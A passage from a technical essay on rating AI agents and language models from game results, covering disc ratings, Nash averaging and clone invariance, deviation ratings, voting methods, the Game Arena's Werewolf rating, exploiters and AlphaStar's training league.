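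The test works because each agent beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, as seen from the origin. If the points surround the origin, each agent beats the next one anticlockwise, which forms a cycle. Otherwise, all the points fit within half a turn, and the agent furthest clockwise beats all the others.

In the transitive case, the points can be rotated until every v is positive. The formula then becomes

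log-odds of i over j = vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where s = u/v.

Bertrand and colleagues call s an agent's strength and v its consistency. Strength determines which agent is the favourite, while high consistency makes results more lopsided. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.08, 2.43 and 1.21, exactly fit the pool where A wins 55% against both rivals. A now ranks first, and its low consistency accounts for its close results. But strengths of 10, 1 and 0 fit just as well with other consistencies, so gaps in strength, unlike Elo gaps, have no fixed meaning.

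Some large pools can only be reproduced by a sum of several components, each with its own pair of numbers per agent. For a pool of n agents, at most n/2 components are needed. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one component is transitive. The components are orthogonal, so multiplying each agent's v in one component by its v in another and adding up the products gives zero. If two components were transitive, both could be rotated to have only positive v's, and the sum would be positive rather than zero. Bertrand and colleagues therefore classify a game as mainly transitive or mainly cyclic according to its largest component.

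This classification can go wrong because a transitive pool may have no transitive component. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) gives an example that splits into exactly two cyclic components, though it describes such cases as rare. It also shows that the transitive component, when there is one, can rank agents in the wrong order. To fix this, the paper compresses the win rates before fitting Elo, so that a 95% win rate counts hardly more than a 55% one. With enough compression, the fit recovers the order of any transitive pool without ties. The method requires knowing which agent in each pair wins more often, and confirming that a 55% win rate is above one half takes about 270 games.

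### Tests on hidden win rates

Bertrand and colleagues tested each model's predictions by hiding 20% of the entries in a win matrix and fitting the model to the rest. They first used artificial games that mixed the log-odds of an additive game with those of a cyclic one. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, converted from their mean squared errors on the hidden entries.

| Share of additive game | Elo | Multidimensional Elo, 3 numbers | Disc, 2 numbers | Disc, 4 numbers |
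|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 19 | 19 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 25 | 12 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 0% | 28 | 6.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The disc rating can describe either game alone with two numbers per agent, but it needs four to describe an even mixture of the two games. The artificial data suit the disc rating well because they contain no luck and consist of exactly the two patterns that four numbers can represent.

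The comparison is also unfair to multidimensional Elo. The method starts with Elo ratings, which fit a purely additive game perfectly. Its error of 5.2 points on such a game arises because Bertrand and colleagues fitted their version to win probabilities instead of log-odds. The table is therefore weak evidence about which of the two original methods is better.

They then used win matrices from real games played by programs. Averaged over these games, the disc rating predicted hidden entries better than their version of multidimensional Elo, with fewer numbers per agent. They show these gains only in charts. The largest gains were in Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, which both have strong cycles. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, extra numbers did not improve predictions, and they could not explain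 why.

The gains were smaller for human StarCraft II matches, where many pairs never meet and the recorded win rates are noisy. Adding a second number per player made the model overfit significantly, so Bertrand and colleagues added a penalty that pulls every v towards 1, which brings the model closer to Elo. With the penalty, the disc rating could predict better than Elo.

Lee and Chen (2025) also constrain their model in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*. It can have any number of components, but they cap the components' total size, which makes the fitting problem convex. The model predicted StarCraft II results better than Bradley–Terry. In Tang and colleagues' test, a model with several numbers per player and no such constraint did worse than Elo on StarCraft. The tests differ in other ways, but constraining the model seems to matter at least as much as the choice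 of formula.

In Lee and Chen's best model, more than 70% of StarCraft II triples violate transitivity, whereas Bertrand and colleagues conclude that the game is transitive, though less so than chess. The two papers define transitivity differently. Lee and Chen require roughly the strong transitivity described in the previous section, which a pool can violate without containing a cycle.

### The cost in games

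Tang and colleagues' model has eight numbers per player. On the StarCraft record, that means estimating about 176,000 numbers, with 2.4 games per number. Elo has only one number per player, so it has 19 games per number. To isolate the effect of the amount of data, Tang and colleagues also generated two records from the same win probabilities between 888 AlphaStar agents, one with 787,656 games and the other with ten times as many. How the methods compared depended largely on the amount of data.

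Lee and Chen prove that halving the typical error in their method's predicted win probabilities takes about 16 times as many opponents per agent in the worst case. No other method can improve on this worst-case rate. With a single rating per agent, four times as many games are enough to halve the error.

The Game Arena's chess record averages about 12 games per pair among its 39 models. For an evenly matched pair, that gives a standard error of about 100 points in the rating difference, so even a sizeable stylistic advantage would be hard to distinguish from luck. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) describes a less demanding approach for such records. It sorts players into a few categories and uses the errors of an Elo fit to learn a small table of which categories counter which.

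Plomecka and colleagues publish several numbers per model as a skill profile. Fifteen AI researchers rated how much each of the Arena's games demands six skills, such as planning and reasoning about other players. The profile combines these ratings with the model's results in each game. It can suggest that one model plans better than another, but it doesn't represent cycles within chess or any other single game.

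### From predictions to a ranking

A model that predicts every pairing correctly still does not rank the agents if its predictions contain a cycle. Lee and Chen note that their model does not define an overall ranking, though it can score agents by their average results against a chosen group of opponents.

Another option is to choose the order that conflicts least with the predictions, for example the one with the highest product of the probabilities that each agent beats every agent below it. In the example with odds of 8, 4 and 2, the order A, B, C has the highest product, 0.89 × 0.80 × 0.33 = 0.24, and the order C, A, B is next with 0.12. The order A, B, C still places A above C, even though C beats A two times out of three.

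Finding the best ranking is generally impractical in large pools because there are so many rankings to check. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) proves that it becomes easy if the log-odds follow the two-number disc formula exactly. Sorting the agents by their angle around the origin gives a circular order, and the paper's method calculates where to cut the circle to get the best ranking.

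They tested this on 63 language models, replacing game results with scores that other language models had given to their answers. Each of 3,600 small datasets covered seven models of similar quality, one judge and five questions. Cycles appeared in 35% of the datasets, and the two-number formula accounted for 89% of the squared log-odds.

Neither figure shows that the models really beat each other in cycles. Bradley–Terry is a special case of the two-number formula, so the formula can fit well even when there are no cycles. With only five questions per dataset, luck can easily create a cycle among seven similar models. After Liu and colleagues reduced each dataset to its two-number fit, only 118 of the 3,600 still contained a cycle.

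In the datasets with cycles, their ranking fell short of the best possible order by 44% less than ranking by average log-odds did. Over all 3,600 datasets, however, ranking models by the number of opponents they beat did slightly better than their method.

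## Nash averaging and later equilibrium ratings

A ranking can change when the pool gains a clone, an agent that performs identically or almost identically to one already there. Clones are common in AI because developers release several versions of a model and training runs save many similar checkpoints. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in the same paper that introduced multidimensional Elo, and designed it so that adding clones does not change the ratings. Later methods extend the idea to games with more than two players.

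### How clones distort a rating

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. A 99% win rate means log-odds of 4.6, so each agent has one result of 4.6 and one of −4.6, which average to zero. Now suppose we add an exact copy of C.

| | A | B | C₁ | C₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| C₁ | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
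| C₂ | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B moves to the top because it now has two opponents that it nearly always beats, and A drops to the bottom because it nearly always loses to those two, even though no player has changed how it plays. A Bradley–Terry model fit to an equal number of games for each pair would put B about 180 points above A.

A developer whose agent beats C could exploit this by entering more copies of C. Removing duplicates by hand is difficult because two neural networks with different weights may play almost identically.

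Clones can distort ratings in a transitive pool too. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one copy of B, a balanced Elo fit predicts that A beats C in 78% of games. With ten copies, they report, the prediction falls to 63%, because A and C then play mostly against versions of B, and A does only slightly better than C in those games. As the number of copies grows, the prediction approaches 57%, the value given by adding the A–B and B–C rating gaps.

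When agents are scored on tasks, a redundant task has the same effect. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, adding a fourth task nearly identical to the third reverses the whole ranking.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Near-copy of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

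### The meta-game

Nash averaging uses the game from the first section, in which two players each pick an agent to send into a match. In this meta-game, each player's payoff is the log-odds of its agent beating the other's, and the players can use mixed strategies.

The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so an equilibrium mixture at least breaks even against every agent. If pⱼ is the weight of agent j in the mixture and aᵢⱼ is the log-odds of i beating j, this means that

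Σⱼ pⱼaᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every agent i.

The sum on the left is also agent i's rating, its average log-odds of beating opponents drawn from the equilibrium mixture. The highest possible rating is therefore zero, and every agent with a positive weight has a rating of zero. If one of them were rated below zero, the mixture's average log-odds against itself would be negative, which is impossible.

Some meta-games have many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which spreads the weight as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. They prove that exactly one such equilibrium always exists.

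If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight. In an additive pool, the ratings are then the Bradley–Terry ratings with the best agent set to 0, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 become 0, −120 and −241 on the Elo scale.

The results differ more in the earlier pool where A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Elo ranks B first, while Nash averaging gives all the weight to A and rates A, B and C at 0, −35 and −35. This ranks the right agent first, but because only results against A count, it rates B and C equally even though B nearly always beats C.

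### Solving the clone example

In the original cycle, the equilibrium conditions for A, B and C are

4.6(p_B − p_C) ≤ 0, 4.6(p_C − p_A) ≤ 0 and 4.6(p_A − p_B) ≤ 0.

So p_B ≤ p_C ≤ p_A ≤ p_B. All three weights must be 1/3, and all three ratings are zero.

After C is copied, the conditions are the same except that p_C is now the combined weight of C₁ and C₂, which is still 1/3. Any split of that weight between the copies gives an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives each copy 1/6. A's rating is 4.6 × (1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6) = 0, and the other ratings are also zero.

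The same reasoning applies to other pools. Every opponent does equally well against C₁ and C₂, so moving weight from one to the other changes no agent's average. If the original pool has only one equilibrium, adding a clone only splits the weight of the agent it copies.

When there are several equilibria, adding a copy of an agent can still change the ratings. Suppose A and B are exactly even, A beats D in 60% of games and B beats D in 90%. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, and maximum entropy gives each of them half the weight, which puts D at −226 points. If B is then copied, maximum entropy gives A, B and the copy a third each, so B's combined weight rises from a half to two thirds and D's rating falls to −278. Balduzzi and colleagues state the invariance without this exception, but they prove it only for the set of equilibria and do not prove that the entropy rule picks matching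 equilibria before and after the copy is added. Exact ties are rare in long records but can easily occur when a pair has played only ten games.

For agents scored on tasks, one side of the meta-game chooses agents and the other chooses tasks on which those agents do badly. In the table of tasks above, the equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1 and 30% on task 3. A and C are both rated 85.06, and B is rated 85. Adding the near-copy of task 3 doesn't change these ratings, because the equilibrium gives the copy no weight.

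### A second look at Atari

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores on 54 Atari video games. The 20 agents included a human baseline, an agent that acts at random and several programs that appeared twice because their scores came from different papers. They rescaled the scores in each game so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.

The human came eighth by plain average, with 0.470 to the best program's 0.755. Under Nash averaging, the human tied for first with four programs at 0.354. Only five games had any weight: Double Dunk (32%), Centipede (29%), Private Eye (22%), Asterix (13%) and Montezuma's Revenge (about 5%). In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, the average agent got less than a tenth of the best score.

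Balduzzi and colleagues took this to suggest that programs seemed better than humans only because the suite had too many games that favored programs. The tie is weak evidence for that, since all agents with weight in an equilibrium must tie. To get weight, the human only needed to do well in a few games that the programs played badly. The result does show how much the programs' lead depended on giving every game equal weight.

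Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, repeated the exercise with newer programs, including Agent57 and MuZero. These better programs ended the tie for first place, but the human still ranked seventh of 20 by one of the paper's equilibrium ratings, which gave more weight to hard games. By plain average, the human ranked 18th.

### Ties at the top

In the previous section's cycle, A beats B at odds of 8 to 1, B beats C at 4 to 1 and C beats A at 2 to 1. Row averages put A 120 points above the other two. Nash averaging rates all three at zero, with weights of 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C.

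The weights cannot serve as a tie-breaker. C has the largest weight even though its row average is tied for the lowest, because the mixture must include a lot of C to offset A's lopsided results against B.

Marris and colleagues defend such ties, arguing that when each of several models is best at something, ranking them requires a further assumption about which strengths matter. That is a good reason to accept a tie if future opponents can choose an agent to counter one's own. But if the opponents are a fixed, known group, the agent that scores the most points against them is the better choice, and Nash averaging does not identify it.

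### Sensitivity to small errors

A small change in one win rate can move a rating a long way. Suppose A beats B in 82% of games, B beats C in 82%, and A and C are almost even. (Balduzzi and colleagues give a similar example in log-odds.)

| | C beats A in 50.5% of games | A beats C in 50.5% of games |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of A, B, C | 49.7%, 0.7%, 49.7% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Rating of A | 0 | 0 |
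| Rating of B | 0 | −263 |
| Rating of C | 0 | −3 |

B loses 263 points when A's win rate against C changes by one percentage point, even though B plays in none of those games. On the left, the agents form a cycle, so B ties with the others. On the right, A beats everyone, and B's rating depends only on its poor record against A. Telling the two cases apart with 95% confidence would take about 27,000 games between A and C.

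Balduzzi and colleagues reply that if every estimated log-odds is within ε of the true value, no agent's average log-odds against the estimated mixture can exceed ε. In the example, someone who wrongly put all the weight on A would be at only a slight disadvantage against C. This guarantee is useful to a player who has to choose an agent, but less useful to someone publishing a leaderboard, because it does not cover the ratings of individual agents. A smoothed version of the equilibrium is more stable, but Balduzzi and colleagues note that it is no longer immune to clones.

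When two agents have played only a few games, one may have won them all. The estimated log-odds are then infinite, and the method needs an adjustment, such as the imaginary games used in Bradley–Terry fits. The size of that adjustment can affect the equilibrium.

### Unusual opponents and tasks

A single unusual result can also dominate the ratings. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to AgentBench, which scores 25 language models on eight practical tasks. GPT-4 ranked first on every task except online shopping. The equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on online shopping and the rest on household tasks, and GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

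They also tested how much the result depends on the pool. With eight programs on 54 Atari games, four programs tied for first and four games received weight. After they added a human and a random agent, the human replaced one of the four tied programs, and only one of the four games, Breakout, kept any weight. Part of this change may come from the scaling, because the random agent can set a new zero point for each game. Without scaling, all the weight would have gone to Skiing, where every score is below −10,000.

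When agents play each other, win rates are already on the same scale, but an unusual opponent can have the same effect as an unusual task. An agent that is mediocre against most of the pool but beats the strongest agent gets weight in the equilibrium, and every other agent's rating then depends partly on its results against that agent.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They call Nash averaging "a harsh master", warn that it is only as good as its data, and recommend it for large and varied sets of agents and tasks. They also accept that users may have good reasons to prefer other weights. Concentrating weight on the one task where the leader fails is useful to an evaluator looking for weaknesses. But a faulty task could get the same weight as a real weakness, so someone still has to examine the tasks that receive weight.

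### Games with more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, computers can find an equilibrium quickly by linear programming, and all equilibria have the same value. With more players, or when one player's gain need not be another's loss, equilibria can be very hard to compute, and different ones can give different ratings.

One alternative is α-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues published in 2019. It replaces the equilibrium with a process of repeated challenges. In a simplified version, a random rival challenges the current champion at each step and takes over if it usually wins. An agent's rating is the long-run share of time it spends as champion. In a three-agent cycle, each agent is champion a third of the time.

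α-Rank works for any number of players, but Marris and colleagues point out that it is not immune to clones. If C is copied in the 99% cycle, A loses its title twice as quickly because it has two rivals that beat it. The shares become 20% for A, 40% for B and 20% for each copy of C, so B comes out on top as it did with plain averages.

Another approach uses correlated equilibria. A hypothetical referee draws a combination of moves from a known distribution and privately tells each player which move to make. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the referee and always make one particular move. Linear programming can find both kinds in games with any number of players, but the payoff table soon becomes enormous. For a record of seven-player Diplomacy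 games with 52,958 players, it would need more than 10³² entries.

In 2022 Luke Marris and several colleagues proposed payoff ratings, which rate each agent by its average payoff under such an equilibrium. Choosing the maximum-entropy equilibrium makes the ratings unique, but they are then no longer immune to clones, because extra copies of an agent can change how the entropy rule distributes the weight.

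### Choosing tasks that separate models

In Nash averaging, the task player puts weight on tasks where agents score badly, even if no agent can do them. Suppose model X scores 90% and model Y 60% on one task, while both score 2% on another. The task player puts all the weight on the second task, so X and Y tie.

In 2025 Siqi Liu and colleagues proposed a three-player meta-game for evaluating language models. Two players choose models and try to beat each other, and the third chooses the prompt. The third player's payoff is the gap between the two models, whichever is ahead. In the example, the third player would choose the first task, where the gap is 30 points, because there is no gap on the second. This design still gives extra weight to difficult tasks, but only if at least one model can do them.

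### Deviation ratings

The three-player game is not zero-sum, so Nash averaging does not apply to it. Marris and colleagues developed deviation ratings for such games. Like Nash averaging, these ratings do not change when copies of an agent are added. An agent's rating is the average amount that a player would gain by always choosing that agent instead of following the referee's recommendations in a coarse correlated equilibrium. Since no player can gain from this in equilibrium, no rating is above zero.

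The method avoids the entropy rule. It first finds the distribution that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. It then fixes the ratings of the agents whose gains cannot go any lower, and repeats the process for the remaining agents until every agent has a rating. Several distributions may produce the same gains, but the choice among them doesn't affect the ratings.

A clone only adds a second copy of a gain already in the calculation. In the earlier example where A and B are even and both beat D, this method rates D at −382 points whether or not the pool contains a copy of B. That rating is D's result against B alone. In two-player zero-sum games with a single equilibrium, deviation ratings match Nash averaging apart from a constant.

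Marris and colleagues tried deviation ratings on LiveBench, which scores language models on 18 tasks. They turned the scores into a three-player game in which each model player's payoff is the difference between the two models' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first, so deviation ratings can produce ties, as Nash averaging does. Each of the four had a task that mattered most for its place, such as code generation for Claude and Connections puzzles for GPT-4o.

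They also used ratings to select strategies in two small games. Starting with eight random strategies per player, they repeatedly replaced the worst quarter with new random ones. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, selecting by either deviation rating or plain average brought the group closer to equilibrium. In Sheriff, a bargaining game that is not zero-sum, only selecting by deviation rating did. Two small games are not much evidence, but they include the type of game the method was designed for.

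### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election in which each task or game is a voter that ranks the agents. The method uses only the order of the scores, so they need no common scale. They recommend maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s. For each pair of agents, the rule takes the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. These margins become the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum meta-game, and the result is its equilibrium mixture over the agents.

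For the cycle with odds of 8, 4 and 2, suppose each pair plays 90 games and each game counts as a vote. The margins are 70, 54 and 30, which give weights of 35% for A, 19% for B and 45% for C, close to those of Nash averaging. But if A and B played 900 games instead, their margin would be 700 and the weights would change a lot. Counting games as votes therefore requires a balanced schedule or a correction for an unbalanced one.

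Maximal lotteries are immune to clones of agents. They also pick a single winner whenever one agent beats every other in a majority of votes. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners, solve the game again for the remaining agents and repeat. On AgentBench, this ranked GPT-4 first, followed by five other models, with no ties among these six. On Atari, Rainbow came first under all nine voting methods tested, and adding the human and the random agent hardly changed the order of the other eight.

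These rankings are more stable than those of Nash averaging because a few unusual tasks cannot override the rest. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one.

Voting does not protect against copied tasks, however. In the table with three tasks, A beats both B and C by two votes to one. With the near-copy of task 3 as a fourth voter, every pair ties 2–2. Lanctot and colleagues reject immunity to copied tasks because it would stop evaluators from giving an important task extra weight. Evaluators then have to look for accidental duplicates themselves, which Nash averaging was meant to make unnecessary.

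Voting methods can also predict results. Lanctot and colleagues used 28,049 human games of Diplomacy to rank the players, then measured how well each ranking matched the finishing orders in 3,000 other games. Over 50 random splits of the data, Copeland's method, which counts how many opponents a player beats, had the lowest error and did significantly better than Elo. Borda, another voting method, did significantly worse than Elo. They did not report results for maximal lotteries, which would have needed a table of about 2.8 billion pairs.

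### The Game Arena's Werewolf rating

The Game Arena uses a three-player meta-game to rate language models at Werewolf. Two werewolves play against a village made up of a seer, a doctor and four villagers, and each team wins or loses together. The village has a slight advantage under the Arena's rules, winning 56.7% of 500 games when Gemini 3 Pro Preview controlled all eight players.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first calculate v(model, role), the share of games that each model wins in each role. In the meta-game, two players choose models and a third chooses the role. Their payoffs are

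first model player: v(first model, role) − v(second model, role)

second model player: the same number with the opposite sign

role player: the size of the difference, ignoring its sign.

Suppose one model wins 50% of its games as a werewolf and 58% as the seer, while another wins 40% and 55%. The role player gets 0.10 for choosing the werewolf and 0.03 for the seer, so it chooses the werewolf.

A Nash equilibrium might put all the weight on one role, which would make the ratings very sensitive to luck in that role's results. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore use the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium, which spreads the weight over more roles and models. A model's rating is its average result against combinations of opposing model and role drawn from this equilibrium.

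They also reduce the differences before solving the game. They treat each win rate as a normal distribution and calculate the probability that a draw from one model's distribution exceeds a draw from the other's. In the example, this gives the first model a 56% chance as a werewolf and a 52% chance as the seer. They do this to give less weight to uncertain results, but their formula uses the standard deviation of a single game, √(v(1−v)), which does not shrink as the models play more. A win rate from 100 games therefore gets the same weight as one from 10,000.

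The table compares the resulting ratings with Elo ratings calculated from the same 31,472 games, with 95% intervals.

| | Equilibrium rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
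| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

The equilibrium rating ranks the models in the same order as Elo, and this order is also consistent with OpenSkill, a rating system similar to TrueSkill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that the equilibrium rating has tighter intervals and separates the models better, while OpenSkill and a version of Elo for groups separate the top models poorly.

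The Elo ratings in the table do not support this. The Elo intervals do not overlap for 23 of the 28 pairs of models, compared with 22 pairs for the equilibrium rating. Both methods separate Gemini 3 Pro from the rest and leave the order of the next three uncertain. The group Elo in their comparison may be calculated differently from the Elo in the table, but the equilibrium rating is not clearly more precise than ordinary Elo here.

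Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also object that Elo mixes up a model's skill with its luck in drawing roles, but this luck has little effect in a tournament this large. Over 4,000 games with random roles, the share of games that a model plays as a werewolf typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points. If villagers win 13 points more often than werewolves, this changes the model's overall win rate by about 0.1 points. Role luck would matter much more in a tournament of 50 games.

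The ratings by role are more useful for describing how the models play. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were rated lower as the seer, who has to share secret knowledge without arousing suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

The role player may have had little influence on the ranking. If one model is the best in every role, both model players always choose it, so no role shows a difference between their choices. Maximum entropy then gives the four roles equal weight, even though half the players in each game are villagers. Werewolf seems close to this case. A separate analysis by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro improved the team's results in every role.

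The Werewolf rating also lacks the immunity to clones that motivated Nash averaging. Extra copies of a model can affect the result of the rating's maximum-entropy rule. They can also affect the win rates, which depend on which other models are playing. If the Arena added several copies of GPT-5 mini, every model would have weaker teammates and opponents more often, and its win rate in each role could change even before the equilibrium was calculated.

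## Leagues and opponents trained to win

Nash averaging stops copies of an agent from changing the ratings, but it cannot account for opponents missing from the pool. No rating method can, because they all start from results within the pool. If a pool contains only rock and paper, paper wins every game and ranks first by any method. Once scissors joins, the three are equal. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) concludes that, in general, an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members are not in the pool.

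Evaluators can look for the missing opponents by training agents to beat a particular agent or group of agents. Agents trained this way are called exploiters.

### Exploitability

In a symmetric zero-sum game, the exploitability of an agent is the average payoff of a best response to it:

exploitability of A = the highest average payoff that any strategy gets against A.

Only an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. The first section described a rock-paper-scissors player who chose rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. That player has an exploitability of 0.25. A player who always chooses paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, but would win every game and earn a high rating in a pool of opponents who always choose rock.

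Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best response, the strategy that wins the most against the agent. Computers can do this in small games, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). In large games, researchers train an exploiter and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. If the exploiter wins 0.2 per game, a best response must win at least that much and may win far more. If the exploiter wins nothing, either the agent has no serious weakness or the training failed to find one.

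*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by training opponents, called exploiters, to beat it. Exploiters won about 1.0 units per round against a version of the program that had trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against much later versions. The program probably became harder to exploit, since the exploiters were trained the same way each time. But exploiters trained with a better method might win much more than 0.25 against the later versions.

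### Adding best responses

A single exploiter exposes one weakness. To find more, researchers can add the exploiter to the population and train another against the enlarged population. The best-known procedure of this kind is policy-space response oracles. A policy is a strategy, and an oracle is the training method that supplies the (approximate) best responses. Each round has three steps.

1. Play the agents in the population against each other and find a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game.
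2. Train a new agent to beat opponents drawn from that equilibrium mixture.
3. Add the new agent to the population.

If the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. In the meta-game between rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium gives each a weight of one third. No strategy beats this mixture on average, so the procedure stops.

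In rock-paper-scissors, ordinary self-play would train each new agent only against the latest one, so the agents would cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each agent would beat its predecessor every time, which is the extreme case of self-play inflation.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the procedure can also stop too early. For example, a population might contain weak versions of rock, paper and scissors that each beat the next in only 60% of games. An equal mixture of the three already breaks even against every opponent, so no new agent can beat it on average. The population then never acquires the stronger versions, which would win far more often against an opponent who always plays rock.

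One way to keep a population of agents varied is to train each agent that has weight in the equilibrium only against the agents it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors, which reduces variety, while training it against scissors makes it beat scissors more decisively.

The experiments used two games of dividing limited resources, including a version of Blotto with ten coins and three areas. With the same number of training runs, the new method produced stronger populations than training agents against the equilibrium or against a plain average of all earlier agents. Self-play did worst, partly because only its final agent was counted. When its earlier versions were included too, self-play in Blotto slightly outperformed both older population methods. Some of the benefit of a population therefore comes from keeping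 old agents.

### Comparing two populations

Balduzzi and colleagues define relative population performance to compare the strength of two populations of agents. Each side chooses an agent from its own population, possibly at random, and the score is the average payoff when both sides choose according to an equilibrium.

For example, suppose one side has rock and paper and the other has rock and scissors. At equilibrium, both sides play rock two thirds of the time, and the first side scores an average of 1/3 per game. If the second side also gets paper, the first side's average score drops to −1/3.

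The score does not depend on which equilibrium one uses. When a single rating describes every agent, the score is the difference between the ratings of the best agents on each side. Adding agents to a population never lowers its score against a fixed opposing population, so the score can track progress even in a game with many cycles. However, two populations tie if each contains an equilibrium of the whole game, even if one is much better at exploiting weak opponents.

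It also compares a population only with another population, and an opponent outside both may still beat either. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) shows that a larger population can have a more exploitable equilibrium. Suppose a population's only agent plays rock and paper half the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.5 per game. If we add an agent that always plays paper, it beats the first agent, so the equilibrium uses only the new agent and an opponent can win every game with scissors.

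The larger population does contain a safer choice, which is to use the original agent two thirds of the time and paper one third. This mixture limits any opponent to 1/3 per game. The equilibrium differs from it because no agent in the population plays scissors. The same paper therefore proposes scoring a population by how well its best mixture does against all possible opponents. This is a better measure of safety, but in a large game it is as hard to calculate as exploitability.

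### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used exploiters on a large scale to train AlphaStar, its program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a league, a maintained population of agents that serve as one another's opponents. DeepMind (2019) compares the league's exploiters to a practice partner who tries to expose a friend's flaws instead of beating everybody.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe twelve learning agents of three types. StarCraft players choose one of three races with different units, and each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Frozen copies of the agents regularly joined the league as opponents. After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 players.

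Main agents were trained to beat every player in the league. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of all types. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and any old main agents that they could no longer beat.

Main exploiters tried to beat only the three current main agents. When one beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to a network trained only by imitating human games. It then looked for another weakness. League exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the league, and had a one in four chance of being reset each time a copy was saved.

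The league weighted its choice of past players as opponents by the learning agent's win rate against them, because with an even choice a strong agent would waste most of its games on players it nearly always beats. Under the main rule, the probability of choosing an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and a larger p concentrates more on the hardest opponents. Another rule used x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength and helps struggling agents. The table shows the chance of meeting each of three opponents, with p set to 2 for illustration.

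| Win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The main rule tends to match agents with opponents they lose to, the opposite of what Balduzzi and colleagues recommend. They wanted a varied population, while AlphaStar's developers wanted one agent per race that nobody could easily beat, and relied on the exploiters for variety.

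### Average strength and robustness

Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map with one race to find out what each part of the league contributed. They measured the main agents' Elo ratings against a fixed set of test opponents. They also measured the relative population performance of each league as a whole, where 50% is even.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
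|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

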